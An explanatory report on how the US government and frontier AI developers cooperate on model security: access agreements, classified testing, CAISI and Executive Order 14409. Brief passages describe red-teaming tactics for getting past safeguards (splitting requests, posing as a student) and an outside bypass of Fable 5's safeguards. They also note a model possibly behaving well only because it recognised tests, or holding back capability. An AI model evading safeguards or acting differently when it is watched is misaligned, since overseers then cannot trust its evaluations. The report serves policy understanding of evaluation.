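# How governments work with private AI companies on frontier model security: classified threat sharing, model testing and the state's role in research

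## What governments and AI companies each bring

Governments and private companies cooperate on the security of frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. They try to find out, ideally before release, whether a new model could help someone break into a power company's network or build a biological weapon. They also try to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing or copying models, which could save those services years of expensive research. Most of this cooperation is voluntary in the United States. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a way for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models but does not authorise mandatory licensing.

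Neither governments nor AI companies could do frontier model security work alone. The companies have the models, most of the engineers who understand them, and the records of how people use them. Governments have classified knowledge about weapons, intelligence on foreign spies, and legal authority.

### What the companies hold

Nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model unless the company agrees. The same is often true after release, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep control of their main models and offer them only as a service. Even the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, depends on its suppliers for access. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026 that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top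 official says* (2026). Earlier that summer, parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 because of a dispute between the company and the administration, to which the NSA was not a party.

The shortage of people is just as serious. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged in 2025 that technical expertise in advanced AI "remains concentrated in a handful of companies" while the government tries to catch up. Horizon's June 2026 guide, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The White House cyber office that reportedly led the drafting of Executive Order 14409 had a few dozen people. Horizon places technical staff in federal offices, so it has a reason to stress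 the gap, but it also credits the NSA with one of the government's strongest pools of cyber talent. That talent is in hacking and defence, though, and training a frontier model takes different skills.

Companies also have usage data, which is easier to overlook. They can see which accounts send which requests, and in what volume. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic alleged that they had used thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with its model Claude. The first traces of such a campaign are in the company's own logs, which government agencies would not ordinarily monitor.

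### What governments hold

A tester can't judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapon design is dangerous without knowing whether it is correct, and the correct answer may be a state secret. The United States keeps much of this knowledge in the three weapons laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA): Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. A company can't solve this problem by hiring a retired weapons scientist. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the general rules for official secrets, forbids departing officials to take classified information with them.

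Government intelligence on foreign services gives companies information that their usage data lacks. A company may notice that a thousand accounts behave alike, but it cannot lawfully intercept the messages of the people behind them, whereas an intelligence agency may be able to. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued three days after Executive Order 14409, tells defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology. It lists what the agencies may offer, including threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, and security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". The memorandum replaced one that President Biden issued in October 2024, which also called for partnerships, according to the summary in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. These offers do not yet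 amount to a regular exchange. In mid-2026, War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argued that a two-way classified channel was still missing and proposed a standing centre to provide one.

Governments also have legal powers to prosecute hackers, restrict exports and cancel contracts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Axios reported that the company responded by shutting off access for everyone. The administration later lifted the restrictions. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the Defense Department had also demanded the use of Claude for "all lawful purposes" and that Anthropic had refused to drop some of its limits. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. During the dispute,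 the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using an Anthropic model.

These powers make the government a useful partner but a risky one to confide in. Axios speculated that American companies might grow wary of showing off their strongest models for fear of further intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, raised a similar question about how the action against Anthropic would affect companies' willingness to comply with a voluntary scheme.

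The main policy in NSPM-11 is for agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly and from several suppliers. Agencies may also develop AI internally where a commercial product would not meet their needs.

### Four terms used in testing

A frontier model is defined by comparison with its contemporaries, so a model can lose that status without changing. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was clearly a frontier model in April 2026. The company held back its public release because the model could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). By late August, Defense One was describing a growing number of models with similar abilities from several developers.

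Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, to find harmful abilities or weak defences. A red-teamer might pose as a chemistry student and try to coax the recipe for a nerve agent out of a chatbot. A security team can also red-team a company, for example by sending in a fake job applicant to see whether he can reach the files that contain the model.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, often with its refusals and filters reduced or removed. For example, a tester gives the model a copy of a program with a known flaw, tells it to break in, and counts how many attempts succeed. Developers frequently supply models with weakened safeguards for this purpose, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains. (NIST is the Commerce Department's standards institute.)

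A safeguard test leaves the model's refusals, filters and monitoring on and measures how well they withstand deliberate misuse. The tester might ask the public version of the same model for help with the same break-in, but present the request as a homework exercise or split it into harmless-looking pieces. The tester then scores the safeguards by how often the model helps.

A model that does alarmingly well in a capability evaluation may still be fairly safe to sell if its safeguards hold. But a foreign intelligence service that steals the model's underlying files can train the refusals away and run the model without any filters. The capability evaluation is therefore a better guide to the damage from theft than a test of the safeguards.

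### Classified information and who may see it

Executive Order 13526 sets three levels of classification. Officials mark information Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". They must be able to identify or describe the damage, and when in significant doubt they must choose the lower level. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 separately governs nuclear weapons information, which it calls Restricted Data, and the order leaves those rules unchanged.

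The order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A private laboratory's discovery does not become classified under the order merely because it is alarming. It is less clear whether the order covers results from a joint test. Officials may also classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something new, and this might include a list of the weapons questions that a model answered correctly.

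A person must meet three conditions to see classified information. An agency must have found the person eligible, which is what people usually mean by a personal clearance. The person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. An official must also have decided that the person has a "need to know", meaning that he or she requires the specific information to carry out or assist a lawful government function. So an engineer with a Top Secret clearance has no general right to read Top Secret reports. The need-to-know condition is also awkward for AI companies, because an engineer who wants a report to protect her employer's model qualifies only if an official decides that she is assisting the government.

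Companies need their own approval, called a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that a company may hold or use classified information. Despite the name, it concerns the organisation more than the building. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI* describes it as a determination of eligibility for firms and universities whose government work involves classified information. The federal regulation in the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* bars a contractor's employees from access until the government makes this finding. A company cannot apply for a clearance itself and needs a sponsor. It also needs further approval to store classified material on its premises.

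The most closely held intelligence also requires a secure facility. Agencies divide reports that could expose their sources and methods into compartments, each with its own list of readers, and call the result sensitive compartmented information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 705* requires people to process, store, use and discuss all such information inside an accredited facility, known as a SCIF, so an engineer who hears a warning there cannot type it up at her desk. NIST's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF)* defines a SCIF as any area, from a single room to a whole installation, that meets the intelligence director's security standards.

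If a test uses compartmented material, the model must run on approved computers inside a secure facility, because the tester cannot paste that material into a company's ordinary cloud service. The agreements that NIST announced in May 2026 allow testing in classified settings. Horizon notes that the Energy Department's laboratories, which operate some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, were the first to host frontier models in such settings.

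### The main government bodies

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that tests frontier models and serves as the industry's main contact in the US government. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. It has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as well as older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic that MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates to August 2024.
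- The NSA runs an AI Security Center, whose task, as the NSA describes it, is to defend the nation's AI by working with industry on the basis of intelligence. Under Executive Order 14409 its director decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models".
- CISA defends civilian government networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure. It helps to design the classified hacking benchmark, yet in April 2026 it had no access to Mythos Preview when the NSA and CAISI did, as Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported.
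- The NNSA, part of the Energy Department, is responsible for nuclear weapons. Its laboratories have the classified facilities and the weapons specialists that testing in this field requires.
- The CIA analyses foreign technology and adopts AI for its own work. Neither of the June 2026 directives gives it a task by name.
- The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and leads the collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI. The director also heads the "Super Intelligence Force", the task force whose creation CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported in October 2026.
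- UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tests frontier models for the British government. The NSA's British counterparts have said that they have access to Mythos through it, according to Axios.

The Treasury has also become important since the spring of 2026, helping to lead work on the hacking benchmark and running a new clearinghouse for software flaws. Outsiders know little about how the new testing scheme operates. A White House official said on 3 August that the administration had settled the details (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*), but in September the White House had still not published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

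### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- 24 October 2024: Biden issues a national security memorandum on AI.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI, four months after its British counterpart changed its name.
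- April 2026: Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from public release because of its hacking ability.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, and NSPM-11 follows on 5 June.
- June 2026: The Commerce Department places export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 3 August 2026: A White House official says that the voluntary hacking tests are final.
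- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- 16 October 2026: Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force has told AI companies to report incidents; its 120 days run past December into 2027.

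## Agreeing on government access to a model

In the United States, government bodies test frontier models under access agreements they negotiate with AI companies. Each agreement is a contract or memorandum that lets officials test the company's models, including new ones as they appear.

### From two agreements to five

The US AI Safety Institute opened inside NIST in February 2024, following President Biden's executive order of October 2023. On 29 August 2024, it announced separate memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. It would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and would collaborate with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements.

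UK AISI had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model came out that June and had shared the results with the American institute, according to Alder's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. American officials therefore saw test results before they had their own agreement.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was important for such testing to happen "at a national level", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported that the agreements came amid a growing push for regulation, including a controversial proposal in California. A company that expects rules to differ between states has a reason to prefer a single federal tester.

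President Trump rescinded Biden's order, the policy behind the agreements, in January 2025, but the agreements stayed in place. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. He kept the testing but complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The centre's revised list of duties, which SSTI summarised, still included voluntary agreements with developers.

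On 5 May 2026 CAISI added partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said at the same time that it had renegotiated the older partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Neither NIST nor the spokesperson said when the renegotiation took place or which terms had changed.

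NIST says the five agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release, in addition to the work in classified settings and with weakened safeguards. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break down that total by company, subject or length, so outsiders can tell that testing was frequent but can learn little about how thorough it was.

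CAISI has been less stable than its agreements. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, left after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

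On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains. CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST still lists some of the center's work under the older initials.

Control of the centre seems to be moving too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The people who see companies' unreleased models may soon work beside the people who set AI policy.

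### The legal form

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the first two memoranda, one with each company, as not legally binding. If that is right, the institute could not have sued a company for providing a model late or not at all.

However, lawyers can draft a memorandum quickly and change it easily, which is useful when a term such as "major new model" may mean something different in a year. NIST stressed in 2026 that it had drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI.

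NIST would not release the 2024 memoranda, and a spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities" to Nextgov/FCW. Outsiders know the agreements mainly through press releases and have to guess what is in most of the clauses.

NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, a published contract from another of its test programmes, gives some idea of what such clauses look like. Under the contract, people try out a company's AI application through an interface that NIST runs with a contractor's help, and NIST keeps the responses. NIST gets no wider access to the company's computer systems, no administrator privileges and no right to change anything. A frontier developer would probably want the same protections, but such limited access would not be enough for a serious capability evaluation, which may require the company to switch its filters off.

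### How deep the access goes

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels of depth.

With black-box access, a tester sends the model questions and reads its answers but can't look inside. Most outside evaluations work this way, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). It is the safest arrangement for the company because the tester learns little about how the model works. But a tester who has only the ordinary commercial interface measures the company's filters along with the model, and limits on the number of requests may keep the tester from running enough trials for a sound result.

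A company can give testers much better access than this without opening up the model. It can switch off the filters, or supply a "helpful-only" version that it never trained to refuse. It can also show testers the model's raw reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, which helps them tell whether the model cannot do a task, is declining to do it or is holding back. Apollo Research, a private testing group, raised a related doubt about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely deceived anyone in tests, but perhaps only because it recognised them as tests. Supplying a helpful-only model is risky because a dishonest tester could use it to plan a real cyberattack.

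Testing a model by asking it questions can also miss rare failures. If a model gives usable weapons advice once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a million such requests from the public would produce it about 100 times.

Grey-box access helps here because it shows some of the model's internal numbers. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and for each it calculates the probability of every possible continuation. A tester who can see these probabilities can work out how likely a particular dangerous answer is without waiting for it to turn up. The probability of the whole answer is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the chance of one fragment given everything before it. Each calculation covers only one exact wording, so someone still has to think of the wordings worth checking.

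At this depth the tester may also fine-tune the model (train it further on the tester's own data). This closely imitates what a thief would do with a stolen copy. The access is risky for the company, because researchers have used a model's output probabilities to work out its size and parts of its design.

White-box access lets a tester inspect every part of a model, including the signals passing through it and the effect of each internal number on its answers, and retrain it towards any goal. Charnock and colleagues judge that this gives the most accurate results, and they cite experiments in which tampering with a model's internals exposed dangerous abilities that questioning had missed. White-box access also gives a spy or careless tester the most information to leak.

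Under one proposal, a government would get black-box access for a minor update and white-box access when a model is a large jump in ability or the decision to release it depends on the result. The rule is sensible but a little circular, since somebody has to judge the size of the jump before the tests that would measure it. NIST's announcements mention weakened safeguards but not raw reasoning or a model's internals.

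Testers need information as well as access. If a model will not answer a question about nerve agents, testers may be able to tell from its standing instructions whether the company told it not to. Companies can also share their own test results, either in full or in very limited form. OpenAI once told METR, another private testing group, only that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones.

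### Whose computers, and for how long

If a test runs on the company's servers, the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained model) stay there. Even white-box testing can work this way, through an interface that returns the model's internal signals without releasing the weights. But the company may be able to see the test questions, which rules out using secret ones. It also makes the other questions less useful, because a company that knew them could train its model to refuse exactly those.

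Testing a model on government computers protects the test questions but creates a second copy of the weights that could be stolen. It also brings in other agencies. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so agencies with their own secure facilities presumably handle the classified ones.

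CAISI is looking for a way to avoid this choice. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes a March 2026 research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for organisations that want to run computations together without showing each other their data. Ideally the company would keep its model confidential, the government would keep its questions confidential, and both would trust the score. One possible tool is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor that runs a calculation without exposing its contents. Charnock and colleagues caution that enclaves still require every party to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools of this kind must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations.

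The length of access matters about as much as its depth. In one to three weeks a tester can run existing tests and find the obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests, repair ones that fail or run them again. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days (about four weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 provides for up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before trusted partners receive it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

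Companies have fair reasons to resist long tests, which require staff to supervise the testers and may delay a launch. A developer also keeps changing a model until shortly before release, so testers who start a month early may examine something rather different from what customers get. Access after release partly solves this problem. It also lets testers repeat their work if the company keeps the same version available.

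### Trade secrets and publication

CAISI's staff see unreleased models from five companies, most of them direct competitors. An evaluator who has seen how one developer solved a problem may pass the idea to another, even if no files are stolen. Staff also move between the companies and the government, as Burns's brief appointment showed.

Other industries have long faced this problem, and their remedies would work reasonably well in an access agreement. An auditor may get an account that expires automatically and opens only the files needed for the job, while a log records every file opened. Auditors can read the most sensitive papers in a reading room on the company's premises. *Frontier AI Auditing* also defines "clean teams", people who may see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. These measures take staff time, and some developers may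 have nobody experienced in running them.

Publication is harder to settle. A company wants to protect its designs and reputation, and both sides want to withhold dangerous details. But if the company can veto publication, the public may see only favourable findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) describes the joint security work in a few lines and refers readers to the companies' own blog posts for details. CAISI has also published its own assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so testing it requires no agreement with the developer. By November 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News.

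### After a bad result

The 2024 announcement provided for feedback on possible safety improvements, and the 2026 one refers to "voluntary product improvements". Neither mentions a power to delay or forbid a release, so the public evidence suggests that a company decides for itself how to respond to a bad result.

There is a good argument for giving government testers early access to a model but no power to block its launch. Developers will hand over an unfiltered model more readily on those terms, and testers can have flaws fixed quietly. This has worked at least once. NIST reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both made concrete security improvements because of research by CAISI and UK AISI.

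The companies could repair those flaws and had good reason to. A finding that a finished, expensive model is too dangerous to sell would be a much harder test of the arrangement. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, but that was the company's own decision.

The government also has powers outside the agreements, such as the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No public evidence shows that CAISI's tests led to those controls, but the published descriptions include no promise to keep test results out of such decisions.

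### How other agencies join in

CAISI has specialists in machine learning and computer security, but it is not a weapons laboratory. Its predecessor set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024 to draw on other agencies' expertise. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part.

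The institute chaired the taskforce, and the members agreed to develop tests and assess risks together, and to red-team models in fields from nuclear and biological weapons to critical infrastructure. In practice, a company deals with CAISI, and evaluators from elsewhere in government may join a test and give feedback through the taskforce. This saves the company from negotiating separately with every agency, and a nuclear laboratory from building its own relationship with every developer.

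Membership in the taskforce does not guarantee access to any particular model. CISA, a founding member, still had no access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. The arrangement also means that more people know about a company's unreleased model, which makes the rules on trade secrets more important and harder to enforce.

### Late, shallow and withdrawn access

Late access is the best documented failure. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Outside evaluators of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had about a week. Anthropic is one of the companies more willing to grant access, so this was probably not obstruction. Developers finish models close to their launch dates, which leaves testers little time.

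Shallow access is harder to notice because it can produce reassuring results. If a tester finds nothing dangerous through an ordinary interface, the model may be harmless, or its filters may have hidden what it can do. Readers can't tell which from the result alone. An agreement can reduce this problem by requiring testers to report what access they had along with what they found.

The government can also lose access to a model, as parts of the NSA temporarily did with Mythos 5. A non-binding memorandum offers little protection against this. The government can also be just as unreliable as the company. For example, a developer may spend months working out procedures with the director of CAISI, who may then be replaced.

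### Does the company set its own test?

The main objection to voluntary access is that the company being tested helps set the terms of the test. It can choose which version of the model the tester gets, how much access to allow, how many days the testing lasts and which documents the tester sees. An agency may also worry that if it presses too hard, it won't get the next model at all. ABC News reported that critics similarly fear CAISI's findings could be softened in deference to an industry that the government largely trusts to police itself.

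Executive Order 14409 partly answers this objection on hacking, because the NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold. Companies still decide whether to take part. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord that leaves even more up to the companies. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

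Defenders of voluntary access can point to its speed. The AI Safety Institute reached its first two agreements about six months after it opened, and the government completed dozens of evaluations in the next two years. The September 2026 accord still described legislation as something that "may make sense" over time. If officials had waited for a law, they might have missed several generations of models.

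This is a good reason to have signed the agreements, but it doesn't justify weak terms. It also leaves out the role the prospect of regulation may have played. The first agreements came during the argument over California's bill and, as Axios noted, the May 2026 ones came a day after reports that the White House was considering clearing new models before release. The timing doesn't prove why the companies signed, and they had other reasons to want the government's help. But if they signed partly to prevent compulsory rules, a government that ruled out legislation would find the next agreement harder to get. A law could be modest, setting a minimum number of days for testing and requiring the company to provide a version without safeguards, while the company and the testers negotiated the rest.

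## Deciding which models to test before release

Government testers don't have the staff or the secure computers to examine every model thoroughly, so someone has to choose the few that need weeks of attention. The US government has chosen them by the amount of computation used to train them, under President Biden's 2023 executive order, and by how well they can hack, under Executive Order 14409.

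### Counting computation

Biden's order required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. They had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their red-teaming. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

This count is useful because a company can do it before training begins. Engineers commonly estimate it as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of words and word fragments in its training text. A model with 500 billion weights and 30 trillion fragments would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just under the limit. With 35 trillion fragments it would need 1.05 × 10²⁶, and the company would have to report it. Officials can apply this rule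 without access to the model, and nobody has to guess which dangerous abilities the model will have.

But computation is only a rough guide to danger. A developer can get strong results from a small model by choosing the training data carefully or by distilling a larger model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a modest example. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic then tested eight other models, and all of them could write the exploit, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending its product, and the exploit was evidently not hard to write. Still, a limit based on computation would treat Haiku and Fable very differently, even though both could write this exploit.

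A count of training operations also leaves out gains made after training. A developer can give a finished model better tools for reading code, let it work longer on each problem, or run a hundred copies on the same target. Any of these may take a model from mediocre to good at hacking without raising the count.

### Measuring hacking ability

A hacking test identifies models that can break into networks, whatever their size. But officials can't run it until they have the finished model or a nearly finished version, so they get the results late. They also depend on the company to come forward. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he ended a rule that required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs in advance.

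The new order is also narrow, because its benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that hacked poorly but could help someone design a pathogen would fall outside it. Biden's order would have covered such a model if it was large enough, and it set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. CAISI can still test for biological dangers under its own agreements, but the new order's early-access provisions would not apply.

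Ability tests can also miss later gains. A low score shows only that the testers, with the tools and time they had, could not get the model to do better. Under the order, agencies must "develop and maintain" the benchmark. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, takes this to mean that agencies will update it as frontier models advance. The order does not require anyone to retest a model after its developer improves it.

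Neither method distinguishes between a model and the products a company builds from it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected security partners. The two products posed quite different risks to the public. Officials can use a designation to decide which model to examine more closely, but they need safeguard tests to judge who should have access to it.

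The two methods would work better together. A government could decide which companies to contact based on how much computation they use to train their models, then use ability tests to decide which models to study closely. The United States now uses only ability tests.

### From Mythos to an executive order

The events behind Executive Order 14409 began in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and shared it with about 150 organisations, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. It shared the model through Project Glasswing, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The partners were to find and fix flaws in widely used software before criminals or foreign spies could find them with a similar model. This meant that a private company was deciding who could start defending that software first.

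By May the White House was planning an executive order, and Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* described Mythos as a major catalyst. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department reportedly disagreed over which of them should evaluate models. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking, though he wanted Commerce involved too. Anthropic, which makes Mythos, had ten weeks of talks with two White House offices, the Treasury, Commerce and the security agencies while they developed the approach, which gave it a chance to influence the order.

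Trump was due to sign the executive order in late May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House cancelled the event after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, the administration's former AI czar David Sacks, and others. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

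The order he signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the draft. The main change was to cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30. Sacks called this a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. But the shorter period leaves testers much less time to design a new test if a model does something unexpected.

Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Lennett notes that both the May draft and the final text ruled that out.

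### Section 3, clause by clause

The White House published the order in full. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the system in consultation with other offices.

Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring hacking ability and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. "Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as both, and objects that nobody outside can then catch the director's errors. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own model's score.

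Section 3(b) sets out what a developer may choose to do:

- Under 3(b)(i), it can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
- Under 3(b)(ii), it can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property apply to this access.
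- Under 3(b)(iii), it can work with the government to select the trusted partners, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

The joint choice of partners is the clearest departure from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic ran itself. The order contains no criteria for choosing them. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that the choice could affect competition, since some companies would get the most capable models before others. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described a more alarming hypothetical in which an administration secretly gives its own party's national committee early access before an election and refuses the other party's.

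Section 3(c) bars officials from treating section 3 as authority to require a licence, preclearance or permit for new models, but section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used such powers to put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under section 5, the order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a company probably could not sue to enforce section 3(c).

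### When the 30 days end

Under section 3(b)(ii), the 30 days run up to a model's planned release to other trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. News reports, including those from DW and Breaking Defense, commonly make the mistake of counting the 30 days back from the public release. The order sets no length for the partners' early access. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered ten would still be within the order's terms.

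Suppose a company called Larkfield is training a model called Heron, which it hopes to start selling in April 2027.

| Date | Step | Basis in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Larkfield tells the government that Heron may be covered | Section 3(b)(i), voluntary |
| 25 January | Officials run the classified benchmark on a late version of Heron | Section 3(a), no set date |
| 1 February | The NSA director designates Heron a covered frontier model | Section 3(a), no set date |
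| 8 February | The government's access period begins | Section 3(b)(ii), voluntary |
| 22 February | Larkfield and officials agree on a list of trusted partners | Section 3(b)(iii), voluntary |
| 10 March | The partners receive Heron | End of the 30 days |
| 7 April | Larkfield releases Heron to the public | Larkfield's decision |

In this calendar, the government gets access 58 days before the public. If the 30 days ended at public release instead, access would begin on 8 March, and the testers would have only two days before Heron went to the partners. They could hardly find a serious weakness in that time, let alone help Larkfield fix it.

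The order limits only the period from 8 February to 10 March, and much could go wrong in the rest of the process. Officials can't run the benchmark in January unless Larkfield lets them use Heron before the 30 days begin, and the order has no rules for this earlier access. Larkfield may also improve Heron in February, which could make the January score too low. If Larkfield contacts the government on 1 March and keeps to its launch plan, officials get at most nine days for both the benchmark and the detailed tests. This last problem is probably the most likely, because developers often finish their models close to launch.

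### What the August framework covers

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed invited companies on 4 August, but the White House did not publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings.

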